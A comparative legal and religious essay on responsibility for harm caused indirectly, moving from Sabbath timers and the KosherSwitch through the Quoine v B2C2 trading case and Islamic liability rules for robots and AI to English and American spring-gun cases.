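Later authorities used the *Nimukei Yosef*'s answer about lamps to permit electric timers. According to Daf Digest's *Understanding "fire" as the actions of man* (2023), they reasoned that everything a timer does goes back to the moment someone set it, so setting one on Friday involves no labour on the Sabbath. The *Machaneh Chaim*, a collection of rabbinic rulings, objected that a lamp lit on Friday is already burning when the Sabbath begins, whereas a timer starts something new. But if an act is complete at release, as with an arrow that does no damage until it lands, it shouldn't matter whether its effect begins at once or six hours later.

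The best-known opponent of timers was Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority of the twentieth century. In a 1976 ruling, described in *Unpacking the Iggerot* (Kurtz, 2025), he declared that there is "no greater denigration of Shabbat than this". He noted that a timer starts its work on the Sabbath itself, but his main argument compared setting a timer with asking a non-Jew to do labour for a Jew on the Sabbath. The Sages forbade such requests, although asking involves only words. Setting a timer involves a person's own force, which he reasoned ought to be more serious. He was sure that the Sages would have forbidden timers if they had known of them, because otherwise people could get almost any labour done on the Sabbath.

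The comparison is stronger than it may look. The sender of a fire goes free if his carrier could have refused, but a timer can't refuse. If the Sages objected even to work that a free person agrees to do, they could hardly have objected less to work done by a timer.

Feinstein made an exception for lights. Letting non-Jews light lamps on the Sabbath was already a custom, and the Rema had recorded a lenient opinion that supported it. As translated in *Timers On Shabbos* (Stein, 2025), Feinstein reasons that lights had become "an exception", so a timer is simply the normal way of operating them. But a timer switches on a lamp the same way it switches on an oven. If he allowed one and not the other, his main concern must have been that timers would leave little of the Sabbath, rather than when the act takes place.

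Feinstein's view seems to have become stricter. Kurtz notes that in 1972 and 1973 he objected only to changing a timer during the Sabbath, but by 1982 he had ruled that one may not eat food cooked by timer on the Sabbath, even when the host follows the lenient view. Yet in 1979 he allowed an alarm clock to wake someone for morning prayers if it couldn't be heard outside the room, without mentioning his general objection to timers.

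Most authorities did not follow Feinstein. Ovadia Yosef, a chief rabbi of Israel, replied that modern rabbis have no power to create new prohibitions and called timers "absolutely permissible". Yaakov Kamenetsky, an American contemporary, joked that extending the Sages' enactments was in the spirit of Reform Judaism. Kurtz thinks this misses Feinstein's point, because Feinstein knew he couldn't legislate and wrote only that timers are "worthy of being forbidden". Peninei Halakha's *Timers* allows timers for ovens and fans as well as lights, and OU Torah's *Adjusting Timers on Shabbos* calls this the widespread practice, except for dishwashers and other noisy machines.

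### Acting on the Sabbath itself

The *Nimukei Yosef*'s answer doesn't help someone who adjusts the timer on Saturday, because the act and its effect then both fall on the Sabbath. Suppose the lights are set to go off at eleven and a man decides to study until midnight. Some authorities forbid him to move the dial because they regard the timer as part of the lamp. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a leading authority in Jerusalem, compared him to someone who shuts a window to keep the wind from blowing out his lamp, since he does nothing to the light itself and only holds off something that would have put it out.

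On this view, people may delay a change but may not bring it forward. They may keep the lights on or off for longer, but they may not make them come on at nine instead of ten. Peninei Halakha follows Auerbach but allows a sick person who can't sleep to have the lights go off sooner. The stricter authorities listed by OU Torah include Feinstein and Avraham Karelitz, who wrote as the *Chazon Ish* and was among the most influential rabbis in Israel's early years.

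The *Chazon Ish* was more lenient about cows. Cows suffer if nobody milks them, and dairy farmers could not afford to lose a day's milk every week. According to an essay on Sefaria, he allowed a farmer to attach the pipes of a milking machine to the udder on the Sabbath while the current was off, and to let a timer start the machine later. He relied on the Talmud's case of the victim tied up before dawn. The sun was not yet up when the killer tied the knots, and the current is off when the farmer attaches the pipes, so the milking is indirect too.

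The reasoning works better when this method is used for a kind purpose than when it is used for murder. The *Chazon Ish* needed only to show that a rule against doing labour allowed causing it when the need was great. He didn't have to show that the farmer was innocent of some wrong to the cow.

Joseph B. Soloveitchik, an American rabbi and philosopher, rejected the comparison, arguing that the sun is absent at night, whereas the electricity is already running when the farmer acts. According to the essay, however, the electricity corresponds to the natural forces that bring the sun up, which are also at work all night, and the timer corresponds to the sun.

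### Switches built to be indirect

Sabbath law allows more *grama* than Rav Ashi's answer suggests. The verse says not to "perform" labour, and the Talmud infers that causing it is allowed. A person whose property is on fire may put barrels of water in the path of the flames, so that the heat bursts the barrels and the water puts out the fire. But the Rema limited this permission to cases of great loss. Without some such limit, people could do all their work indirectly, and the Sabbath would no longer be a day of rest.

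The Zomet Institute in Israel designs devices that fall within this limit. Its "grama phone" sends a pulse every ten seconds or so to check whether anyone has lifted the receiver, and if so it connects the line. Lifting the receiver doesn't complete a circuit. The Israeli army has bought hundreds of these phones for calls that are essential but not matters of life and death. Zomet has also adapted wheelchairs and hospital equipment.

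The Sefaria essay discusses the objection that the Rosh would not count a system as indirect if people routinely use it that way. Someone whose phone always works by *grama* is rather like a winnower who always uses the wind. The essay answers that people do not ordinarily make calls or drive wheelchairs this way, but that answer will become less convincing as the devices become more popular.

The KosherSwitch tested this limit by making the same kind of indirectness available to everyone. When the switch is off, a piece of plastic blocks a pulse of light inside it. Flipping the switch only moves the plastic, and the lamp comes on later, when a pulse gets through. The Orthodox Union's *Is the KosherSwitch Kosher?* adds that the device sends a pulse only if a number it calculates happens to fall within a certain range. The inventor, Menashe Kalati, denied relying on *grama*. JTA reported his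 company's argument that, because of the delays and randomness, "a user's action is not considered to have caused a given reaction".

This is hard to accept, because a person who flips the switch wants light, expects it and gets it within a short time. If someone wired the same switch to a bomb, the randomness wouldn't make him any less a murderer in the ordinary moral sense. We can be unsure exactly when an effect will happen and still know who caused it. Under Rav Ashi's test, purposeful labour also doesn't require an unbroken chain of force.

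The rabbis reacted severely. Yisrael Rosen, the head of Zomet, said that no Orthodox rabbi had permitted such a method "for pure convenience". The promotional video quoted Yehoshua Neuwirth, the author of a standard guide to Sabbath law, as agreeing to the invention, but Rosen produced a letter in which Neuwirth said he had never considered permitting it except for the sick or for security. The video also cited Noach Oelbaum, whose son told JTA that his father saw no technical violation in using the switch but thought it desecrated the spirit of the Sabbath.

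*Will we ever see the light*, a column in The JC, called some of this hysterical. Every Orthodox family the columnist knew controlled its lights with a time switch, and Jews also get round the ban on carrying things in public by putting up an *eruv*, a symbolic boundary. He is right that a clever way round a rule isn't wrong just because it is clever. But someone who sets a timer on Friday has to decide in advance and live with the result, and so gives up control of the lights for the day, whereas the KosherSwitch gives that control back. If the point of the rule is to make people stop managing their surroundings once a week, using a timer mostly respects it, but using the KosherSwitch defeats it.

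Whether it is evasion to make an act indirect on purpose therefore depends on what the rule is for. A hospital that buys a *grama* wheelchair is using the exception for the sort of need that justified it. But in the law of damages, someone who arranged for the wind to finish burning his neighbour's barn so that he wouldn't have to pay for it would be abusing a rule meant to spare people from paying for remote harms.

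### The programmer's mind

Secular judges have also had to decide when a preset act was performed. In April 2017 a trading program owned by the company B2C2 sold about 309 units of ether, a cryptocurrency, for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written nearly all of the program. It normally based its prices on other people's orders, but it couldn't run when there were none, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. That was about 250 times the market rate at the time of the trades.

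The fallback price took effect because of a mistake by Quoine, the company that ran the exchange. Quoine's own program placed around 98 per cent of the orders that kept the market going. On 13 April its staff changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which then stopped placing new orders. Nobody noticed because someone had disabled the alert. Six days later, in the middle of the night, so few orders were left that Quoine's system wrongly classed two traders as unable to cover their loans. It began buying ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

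A court can undo a contract if one side made a basic mistake about its terms and the other side knew. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which reached the Singapore Court of Appeal, two programs had made the contracts while the people concerned knew nothing about them. Four of the five judges held that the court should look to the programmer's knowledge. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. It could do only what its programmer, Boonen, had written it to do, so these judges examined his reasons for writing it that way. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to profit from that.

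The majority found that he didn't. He had wanted to keep the program running and to protect his company if something strange happened, and he had thought it unlikely that anyone would ever trade at that price. The majority also held that the two traders had wrongly assumed Quoine's platform would work, but had not been mistaken about the terms.

The majority's approach resembles the *Nimukei Yosef*'s in that they looked for Boonen's act in the past, when he wrote the code. But they also said that a court should consider what the programmer, or whoever was running the program, knew at any time up to when the contract was made. If Boonen had learned on 18 April that the market was failing and had left his program running to profit, he could not have pleaded that he wrote it innocently. The Talmud's fire-setter is in a similar position if he could mend his broken fence but doesn't.

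The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, thought it artificial to ask what a man who had written the code months earlier knew about these trades. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was easy, because at 6.15 the next morning Boonen himself had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who trade through them don't agree to be bound by an obvious malfunction. The majority replied that they had agreed to exactly that. Both sides had chosen a way of trading that gave nobody a chance to check the price before a trade went through.

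The majority seem right if the question is whether Boonen deserves blame for the trades, since he didn't plan them and had no reason to expect them. But Quoine's defence was about who should keep the money, and on that Mance has the better argument. Boonen knew by breakfast that the bitcoin had reached him through an error, so insisting on keeping them was a new act, done with full knowledge. The strongest argument on the other side is that traders need certainty. B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, although nobody argued that those sales prevented the trades from being undone.

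The majority's rule is harder to apply to a program that learns. The trial judge had said that the law would need to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be "said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law on Unilateral Mistakes in Singapore* discusses whose state of mind matters when such a system makes a contract with no human involved at the time. Boonen could explain why he chose the number 10, but if a system has worked out its own pricing from millions of past trades, there may be nobody whose reasons for the number a court could examine.

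Determinism isn't quite the right place to draw the line either, because the majority's reasoning depended on the programmer having understood what he wrote. A trained system can be deterministic in the court's sense without anyone understanding it. With its settings fixed and any randomness switched off, it should give the same answer to the same input every time, but its developers may have no idea what that answer will be.

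Mance's test avoids this problem because it is applied to the trade, not the code, but it helps only when the error is glaring. The majority's approach could also still work in a looser form. They said that programmers "are not expected to be prophets" and need only have foreseen the type of mistake, not the particular one. The developer of a learning system can often foresee that much, as can a company that has seen its system make one absurd trade and leaves it running overnight.

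## The well-digger and the pusher in Islamic law

The Singapore judges argued about whose knowledge should count. Muslim jurists deciding who must pay for damage first ask who did the damage directly, so they often don't need to know what anyone was thinking.

In the standard case, one man digs a well in a public road and another pushes a stranger's animal into it. The pusher is the *mubashir*, the person whose own act directly produces the harm. The digger is the *mutasabbib*, the person who creates the conditions that lead to the harm. The animal would have survived if either man had not acted, but only the pusher has to pay for the loss. If the animal had wandered in by itself, the digger would have to pay, unless he had permission to dig there.

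The case illustrates article 90 of the Majalla. Starting in 1869, the Ottoman Empire used this code to set out the civil law of the Hanafi school, one of the four Sunni schools of law. According to the Iraq Legal Education Initiative's *The Law of Civil Responsibility* (2018), the Majalla is more a digest of opinions than a modern code, and it leaves out injuries to people. But its principles greatly influenced Iraq's civil code of 1951.

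### Paying without fault

The two men also face different tests of fault. A person who performs an act, "even though not intentionally", must make good the loss (article 92), while a person who only causes an act owes nothing "unless he has acted intentionally" (article 93).

Under the first rule, a man who slips and falls on someone's property pays for what he breaks, and so does a man who destroys another person's goods in the honest belief that they are his own. Even a child pays, out of the child's own property. If the child has none, the victim has to wait, because the guardian owes nothing. In the Talmud, by contrast, when a child carries a fire and burns a haystack, the court makes nobody pay. The Majalla's rule makes sense if the court is only deciding whose money should cover the loss, not judging the child.

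Some modern scholars want to require fault for the direct actor's liability too. *The Condition of Transgression in the Direct Actor's Liability* examines their evidence and states the traditional position that the direct actor is liable unconditionally, while someone who causes harm indirectly is liable only if they transgressed.

The line between direct and indirect destruction can be very fine. Under articles 887 and 888, a man who cuts the cord of a hanging lamp destroys the cord directly and the lamp indirectly. If he splits a skin full of oil, he destroys the skin directly and the oil indirectly. He pays for everything if he had no right to cut, but the distinction would matter a good deal if he had the right to cut the cord.

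Islamic law also makes people pay for harm they cause indirectly more often than the Jewish rules on *grama* do. In Rabbi Yehoshua's example, a man who breaks a shaky fence and lets out his neighbour's animal answers only to Heaven. Under the Majalla, a man who opens someone's stable or birdcage must pay for whatever escapes.

### What "intentionally" means

Under article 924, a person who indirectly causes harm is liable if his act was wrongful, meaning that he had no justification for it. This qualifies article 93, which, read literally, would excuse almost every well-digger, since hardly anyone digs a well intending an animal to fall in. A man who digs a well in the public road without official permission must pay for an animal that falls in, even if he never thought about animals, but he does not have to pay if the well is on his own land.

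Article 923 seems to support the opposite conclusion. If a hunter's gunshot startles an animal, which bolts and breaks its leg, the hunter pays only if he fired to frighten it.

These rules can be reconciled if the test is whether the act was wrongful, and intending the harm is one way for an act to be wrongful. Hunting is lawful, so only a bad purpose could make the shot wrongful, whereas digging up the road without permission is wrongful whatever the purpose.

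*The rule* (Algmaty, 2026) collects different wordings that jurists used for the maxim. In some, someone who causes harm indirectly pays only if he acts deliberately (*ta'ammud*). In another, he pays only if he transgresses (*ta'addi*), while someone who causes harm directly pays even if he neither acts deliberately nor transgresses. The version with "transgresses" fits the well-digger's case much better.

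Modern codes have not settled whether liability for indirect harm requires fault. Jordanian law imposes liability for direct harm unconditionally, but for indirect harm it requires intent, transgression or an act that leads to harm (al-Raqqad, *The Liability of a Causer Who Lacks Discernment*). The third alternative could make the other two redundant if "leads to" means "causes". Most Iranian civil lawyers require fault for indirect harm, but Haji Nouri (2012), in *The Role of Fault in Liability Arising from Causation*, asks whether that requirement comes from Islamic jurisprudence or from the French civil code.

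### When liability goes back to the digger

Under article 89, the person who does an act is responsible for it, not the person who ordered it, unless the person who gave the order compelled the act. This is close to the Talmud's principle that there is no agency for wrongdoing, with an exception for coercion.

A longer version of the maxim in Algmaty's collection has a wider exception, for cases where the direct act results from the indirect cause. The indirect actor then bears the whole loss, unless the direct actor was also at fault, in which case they share it. The Majalla gives the example of someone who sits on the hem of another person's clothes and must pay half the damage when the wearer, not noticing, stands up and tears them.

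Deception is more controversial. Al-Suyuti, a fifteenth-century Egyptian jurist of the Shafi'i school, put the direct actor first even when his act coincides with someone else's deception. New York's café owner took the tips herself, so she is the *mubashir* and the city is the *mutasabbib*. Under al-Suyuti's wording she pays, but under the longer version the city pays everything if she was blameless, and they share the loss if she should have checked. The longer version matches most people's sense of who was to blame better than New York's own law does.

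Algmaty quotes al-Maqqari as reporting that Malikis disagreed about whether a person who brings about a cause is in the same position as one who brings about the result. Al-Maqqari thought that bringing about a near cause does count the same as bringing about the result, though the direct act usually takes precedence.

In cases of killing, the jurists relied partly on a saying of the Prophet Muhammad that if one man holds a victim and another kills him, the killer is executed and the holder is imprisoned. Al-Shawkani, a later commentator, took this to mean that the holder does not count as an accomplice for the purpose of execution.

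The remaining exception applies when the direct cause can't bear liability. Farhan (2025), in *Liability for Errors Resulting from Artificial Intelligence*, cites two cases from a Hanbali work. If one man throws another off a height and a third cuts the victim in two with a sword as he falls, the swordsman is liable. But if a man throws someone into deep water and a whale swallows the victim, the thrower is liable, because a whale has no legal duties.

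The thrower isn't obviously a murderer, since he presumably expected his victim to drown. *The Responsibility of the Indirect Cause in Unintentional Acts Leading to Death* considers how Sunni and Shia law treat a deadly act that kills the victim in a way the offender didn't intend. It can still be intentional homicide, unless the cause of death was neither foreseeable nor a natural consequence of the act. In that case the offender usually owes blood money, a payment to the victim's family. Rava's ruling on the victim tied up in front of a lion was much more lenient.

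### Animals and warnings

Under article 94, nobody is liable for damage that animals do of their own accord, but the detailed rules qualify this heavily. An owner who sees his animal eating someone's crops and does nothing must pay. The owner of a bull that gores must also pay if a neighbour has warned him to tie it up and he lets it loose. Anyone who turns an animal loose on the public road is responsible for any injury it causes.

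A warning has the same effect on the owner of a wall that is about to collapse. If the wall leans over a house, the warning must come from someone who lives there, but if it leans over a public road, anyone may give it. A city chatbot is open to everyone, like the road, so The Markup's reporters could have given a valid warning. By this standard, New York became liable once a reasonable time to act on their report had passed.

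The rules for riders are stricter. Under article 936, a rider whose horse tramples something counts as having destroyed it directly and pays in every case, even though the horse moved its own legs. On a public road he is also liable for a blow from its head or forefeet, but not for a kick from its hind legs or a swish of its tail, because he can't prevent those. Under article 937, he is not liable for damage if he can't hold the horse's head because it won't take the bit. The rider is therefore treated as a direct actor only to the extent that he can control the horse.

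### Robots, whales and slaves

In *Autonomous Vehicles and Tortious Liability*, Omoola (2018) tried to derive rules for self-driving cars from the animal rules by *qiyas*, the method of extending a known ruling to a similar new case.

Farhan, a mufti, prefers the comparison with the whale in an article for Jordan's Iftaa' Department, the country's office for religious rulings, though the article is his own and not a formal ruling. He argues that a machine resembles a whale because neither has legal capacity, so the operator or the programmer must compensate the victim. He calls this duty "clear and unproblematic", though he thinks that punishment needs more legislation. But he also cites the maxim that there is no liability for harm done by a dumb beast unless a person, such as a rider or driver, was behind it. Farhan does not explain why a machine that has been working by itself for hours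 falls under the whale case, in which a human must pay, rather than under this maxim, which often leaves no one liable.

Two 2024 studies from Al-Azhar University in Cairo distinguish between machines by how closely someone controls them. Abdul Majeed (2024), in *The impact of artificial intelligence (AI) in felony on oneself and money*, holds that a person who directs a robot to stab someone commits murder, as if he had held the knife. If a technical fault makes the robot kill against its controller's wishes, the killing is accidental. She would treat autonomous robots as inanimate objects. When a self-driving car is involved in a crash, she holds the negligent party liable, which could be the passenger, the manufacturer or the company that rented out the car.

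Meshaal (2024), in *Robot Crime And Its Provisions In Islamic Jurisprudence*, agrees that a robot under human control is a thing, and that the owner, maker, programmer or whoever caused the harm is responsible for it. For robots in general, she examines two comparisons in the classical books. The comparison with harm done by animals suits a robot that the law regards as a thing. The comparison with offences committed by slaves, who were property but could also do wrong as persons, suits a robot with legal personality.

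A 2025 study from the same university, *Liability for Harm Resulting from the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, concludes that AI systems currently have no legal capacity, and that manufacturers, programmers and operators are liable if the usual conditions for liability are met. It finds nothing in Islamic law that prevents giving AI limited legal capacity, or its own financial personality, if the need arises.

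The most recent of these discussions is *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* by AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, published in June 2026 by the Yaqeen Institute, an American Muslim research organisation. They argue that an AI system can be neither *mubashir* nor *mutasabbib*, because both terms apply only to people who are morally accountable, and that liability must therefore fall on the programmer, the deployer or the user, depending on how the harm came about.

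They reject comparisons with a trained dog or a small child because people can constrain an AI system by design, for example by requiring human approval for some of its actions. They therefore trace most harm to companies that release systems before they are mature. This is a sensible view of the companies but an odd reason to reject the comparison with a dog. People can constrain dogs too, and the owner of the goring bull pays because he could have tied it up and didn't.

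### Does a person take the machine's place?

These writers broadly agree that the machine itself is not liable, at least for now. It does not follow that some human must be the direct actor (*mubashir*). The classification matters because a developer or user who is a *mubashir* pays even if he took every reasonable precaution, while one who is an indirect cause (*mutasabbib*) pays only if he did something wrong.

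The whale case can't settle the question, because throwing a man into the sea is already a terrible wrong. The thrower would be liable on either description, and so would someone who sends out a robot with a knife.

The lamp example is more helpful. After a man cuts the cord, gravity brings the lamp down, and gravity, like a whale, can't owe compensation. Yet the man is still only the indirect cause of the broken lamp. So when the last thing in the chain can't bear liability, it can't take the blame in place of the person behind it, but that person doesn't automatically become the direct actor.

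The rules for riders suggest that to be a *mubashir* he must also have control at the time of the harm. Someone who steers a drone by hand is like a rider, and should pay for what it hits even if he was careful. A user who gives an AI agent a goal on Monday and reads the results on Friday has much less control, and the developer usually has even less, so both are better described as indirect causes.

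The duty to compensate is then less clear than Farhan suggests. Suppose a company tests its delivery robot thoroughly and has a permit for the streets where it runs, but the robot still wrecks a market stall in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The company resembles a man who digs in the road with official permission. Under the ordinary Hanafi rule, neither the company nor the customer who ordered the delivery owes the stallholder anything. AbuTaleb and colleagues would presumably look for a design fault, and they would often find one. But they too hold someone who causes harm indirectly liable only for an impermissible act with a firmly established link to the harm, so if there was no such act, the stallholder bears the loss.

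Jordan's third alternative might help the stallholder, if simply running the robot counts as an act that leads to harm. Another solution comes from Iraqi law. Hamad (2025), in *The legal basis of the responsibility for doing the thing*, argues that when harm done by a thing counts as its custodian's direct action, the court should presume that the custodian transgressed and let him prove otherwise. Hamad limits this to direct action, but the presumption would be more useful for indirect harm by machines, because the company can inspect the robot's software and test records and the stallholder can't. The presumption still wouldn't guarantee payment, since a company could prove that it had been careful.

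The rule about the pusher creates the opposite danger. If the user is the direct actor, article 90 makes him pay for all the harm, and a negligent developer owes nothing. A person at the wheel of a badly designed car, with a second or two to take over, could end up paying for the designer's mistake. This is the moral crumple zone that Porter and colleagues describe. To prevent it, one of the exceptions would have to apply, either because he wasn't really in control, like the rider of a bolting horse, or because his act resulted from the developer's assurances that the car could drive itself.

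Giving AI systems a financial personality could make this worse. A machine that owned money could be held liable for damages, much as a child can under the Majalla, and a court could then treat the machine as the *mubashir*. Under Article 90, the machine would owe all the compensation. The company that built it, like the well-digger, would owe nothing, even if it had been careless and had left the machine with no money.

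## The spring gun: harm by a trap set in advance

A spring gun is a hidden gun that fires when someone trips on a wire tied to its trigger. Unlike the well-digger, the person who sets one wants trespassers to trip the wire, or at least to fear doing so. English landowners set spring guns in their woods after the Napoleonic Wars, when hunger drove many people to poach. For the next century and a half, judges in England and America had to decide whether the shooting was the act of the man who set the gun, who might have been miles away and asleep when it fired.

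### Who fires the gun?

In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man went into a wood to gather nuts, although he knew the owner had hidden nine or ten spring guns there. He trod on a wire and one of the guns wounded him. The Court of King's Bench awarded him nothing. The judges admitted the owner could not lawfully have wounded him in person, but Justice Holroyd reasoned that someone who enters after being warned fires the gun himself. Holroyd added that the shot might have counted as the owner's act if the owner had been there and could have stopped it.

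Justice Best also argued that if landowners couldn't protect their game, they would leave the countryside, and their poor neighbours would lose the landowners' "protection and kind offices".

Twenty years later Judge Sherman refuted this reasoning in *Johnson v. Patterson*, a Supreme Court of Connecticut case about a man who warned his neighbour and then put down poisoned meal for the neighbour's trespassing fowls. Sherman imagined a man who has a right to cross a field, knows there is a spring gun in it, crosses anyway and trips the wire. English lawyers accepted that the field's owner would have to pay, yet this man fired the gun in the same way as the man gathering nuts, so the two cases can't be distinguished by who fired it. The only difference is that the man gathering nuts was trespassing, and nobody claimed that an owner could shoot a man for trespassing.

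Holroyd's distinction between staying and leaving is no better, because it implies that a landowner could turn his own act into somebody else's by leaving.

A warning may not justify a spring gun, even if the trespasser who ignores it chooses to run the risk. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, compare him to someone who keeps walking towards an owner who is threatening to shoot. The owner may relent at the last moment, just as the trespasser may not trip the wire. If the threat doesn't give the owner a right to fire, it is hard to see why a posted notice should give him a right to let the gun do so.

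### The Spring Guns Act

*Ilott* caused strong protest, and in 1827 Parliament took up a bill to ban the guns. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, much of the argument was about whom the guns hit. Robert Peel, the home secretary, said that poachers seldom or never suffered, and that the usual victims were innocent people or keepers. Charles Barclay, an MP who set spring guns on his own land, said that the first person to trip one was his under-keeper, who was chasing a woodcock. Barclay always had the head keeper take out the shot, but the under-keeper didn't know this and lay still for some time, expecting to die.

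Sir John Shelley opposed the bill but admitted that he had never set a spring gun and had only put up a board warning of one. This weakened his case, because if the board alone frightens poachers, the gun is unnecessary. According to Hansard's *spring guns bill*, Lord Ellenborough told the House of Lords that the purpose was to deter theft, which was "as completely obtained by hitting an innocent man as a guilty one". He may have been right about deterrence, but that does not justify shooting people. In the Commons, the MP Wynn had already compared such arguments to the old practice of whipping an innocent boy to improve a prince's behaviour.

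The Act made it a crime to set a spring gun, mantrap or similar "engine" with intent to kill or seriously injure, except in a dwelling house at night. Lord Suffield, who was steering the bill through the Lords, dropped a clause about civil claims as unnecessary. According to Hansard, he explained that once setting the gun was a crime, the victim could sue as a matter of course.

Market gardeners near London asked for another exception, for gardens with a seven-foot wall and a conspicuous notice. The Commons voted it down by 40 to 23. Hansard records that Lord Althorp opposed it because he would not allow a spring gun anywhere that a man could not lawfully fire a gun himself. In the same debate, Stephen Lushington described a friend who had told his gardener to load a spring gun with powder only. The gardener ignored him, and the gun killed a man. Lushington thought his friend was not to blame.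 That seems generous, since anyone who has a spring gun set in a garden should expect that somebody may load it wrongly.

The ban later became section 31 of the *Offences Against the Person Act 1861*. Under that section, a person who takes over land and knowingly leaves someone else's trap in place counts as having set it. Prosecutors rarely use the offence, but they did in *R v Cockburn* (2008). Nigel Cockburn had hung a heavy steel plate studded with about twenty four-inch nails inside his shed, so that it would swing down at anyone who opened the door. It struck an army officer who was there on a lawful search and had put his arm in front of his face to protect it. Cockburn's lawyer argued that the device was not an "engine" because only gravity moved it. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument and upheld the conviction.

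### The tulip garden and the farmhouse

The English courts still had to deal with a shooting from before the Act. Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his house. After thieves took £20 worth of flowers and roots, he set a spring gun there and put up no notice. Bird, who was nineteen, climbed in to fetch a neighbour's stray peafowl, and the gun wounded him severely above the knee, as Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook* recounts.

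Bird won his claim for damages in 1828. Damages for such injuries were not fixed, but according to a Lords speech in Hansard, a boy who had trespassed to cut a stick from a hedge got £160 for a spring-gun wound a few years earlier.

Best, who had decided against the man gathering nuts, was chief justice in *Bird v Holbrook*. This time he treated the missing notice as crucial, because it showed that Holbrook had set the gun to injure people and not to keep them out. The evidence supported him, since Holbrook had asked an acquaintance not to mention the gun, "lest the villain should not be detected". Justice Burrough gave a different reason, that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly."

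Holbrook could have avoided liability by putting up a sign, on Best's reasoning, but Burrough's reasoning gave him no right to shoot a trespasser even after a warning. Signs were also less useful than they sound. One speaker in the Commons in 1825, quoted in Hansard, guessed that only one landowner in 20,000 used these devices, so a rambler had no reason to suspect that any were nearby.

American courts came to prefer Burrough's view. The best-known case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Bertha Briney had inherited an unoccupied farmhouse, and over ten years intruders broke its windows and stole from it. She and her husband Edward boarded it up and posted "no trespass" signs. In June 1967 they tied a 20-gauge shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed the gun at stomach height, then lowered it towards the legs at Bertha's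 suggestion. Nobody could see the gun from outside, and no sign warned of it.

A month later Marvin Katko, a gas station attendant, broke in to look for old bottles and fruit jars. When he started to open the bedroom door, the gun blew away much of his lower leg. He spent forty days in hospital and was left with a permanent deformity. He pleaded guilty to larceny and paid a $50 fine. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the state's highest court upheld the award. It didn't decide whether a burglar should be able to collect punitive damages, because the Brineys' lawyers had failed to raise the point at trial.

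Both Brineys testified that they only meant to scare intruders, and Justice Larson, dissenting, thought the jury should have decided whether that was true. But a gun that nobody knows about can't scare anyone until it fires. A later section of the Iowa Code, *Spring guns and traps* (2017), makes it a crime to set a spring gun, or any trap meant for people that can seriously injure them, "in any place", with no exception for a house at night.

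### If the owner had been there

The Iowa judges relied on section 85 of the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American common law written by the judges, professors and lawyers of the American Law Institute. Under that section, a landowner may not use a deadly device to do what he could not lawfully do if he were present, even if he gives warning. The *Restatement (Second)* keeps this rule. The Brineys could not lawfully have shot a man for taking fruit jars, so they could not lawfully set a gun to shoot him.

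A second objection to spring guns is that they shoot whoever trips them, whether a burglar or a child. Charles Tennyson, who introduced the English bill, called the gun an "indiscriminating machine". The victims in American cases included a policeman trying the door of a shoe repair shop.

The two objections are independent. If the Brineys had owned a camera that could recognise thieves without error and fire only at them, it would have met Tennyson's objection, but they would still have had no right to shoot Katko. Barbed wire can injure a lost child as easily as a thief, and it may hurt a harmless trespasser more than the owner could lawfully do by hand, yet the law allows it. Bohlen and Burns therefore doubt that there is any general principle against doing indirectly what one may not do directly. They think courts tolerate barbed wire because the injuries are slight, people usually know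 to expect it, and no owner can patrol a whole boundary. If they are right, section 85 is a rule about deadly force, not about every kind of harm.

The case is harder when a trap hits someone its owner could lawfully have shot in person. Suppose a spring gun in a hallway shoots a man who has come to murder the family asleep upstairs. The father could lawfully have shot him, so under section 85 he is not liable to the man. Courts have applied the same reasoning to thieves. In *United States v. Gilliam*, a spring gun killed a thief breaking into its owner's goose house, and the court held the killing justified because the goose house counted as part of the home. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1903) considered a gun in a melon patch, when Texans could kill to prevent theft at night. The trial judge had told the jury that the owner should win only if the person shot had really come at night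 to steal melons.

The word "really" matters because an owner who shoots in person gets more leeway. If he reasonably mistakes a drunk neighbour for a murderer, he may have a defence, but he has none if his spring gun shoots the same neighbour in the same circumstances. Bohlen and Burns explain that an owner who is present has to believe in the danger and always has some chance of noticing his mistake. Because a gun can't detect a mistake, an owner who relies on one takes the risk of being wrong about who comes through the door.

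But the person who sets the trap may also be lucky, and in *People v. Ceballos* (1974) the Supreme Court of California refused to let a criminal case depend on luck. Don Ceballos lived alone over his garage. After a theft and then an attempt to force the lock, he mounted a loaded .22 pistol inside, aimed at the centre of the doors. Two days later, while he was out, two unarmed boys came back to the garage. Stephen, who was sixteen, forced off the lock with a crowbar, pulled open the door and was shot in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and he received probation.

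Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot Stephen in person to stop a burglary. The judges held that he couldn't have, since nobody was at home for the boys to endanger. They added that the argument would have failed even if he could have, because a person who is present may realise that he doesn't need to shoot, while deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion". If a man's guilt depended on who opened the door, the law would give him no standard to follow when he set the gun.

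This is right about blame. Two fathers who set identical guns in identical hallways have taken the same risk, even if one gun stops a murderer and the other kills a firefighter. But it would be perverse to make the first father compensate the man who came to kill his children. The civil rule and the Californian criminal rule can therefore both be correct, because the first father may deserve punishment for setting the gun without owing anything to the person it shot.

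### The lighted squib

People who set spring guns generally meant to hurt somebody, which made it easier to hold them responsible. When the harm was unintended, or other people contributed to it, courts needed another way to decide how far responsibility extended. Eighteenth-century English judges asked whether the injury was direct or consequential. If a man threw a log into the road and it struck someone, the victim sued in "trespass", but someone who tripped over it later had to bring an "action on the case". A victim who chose the wrong form could lose an otherwise good claim.

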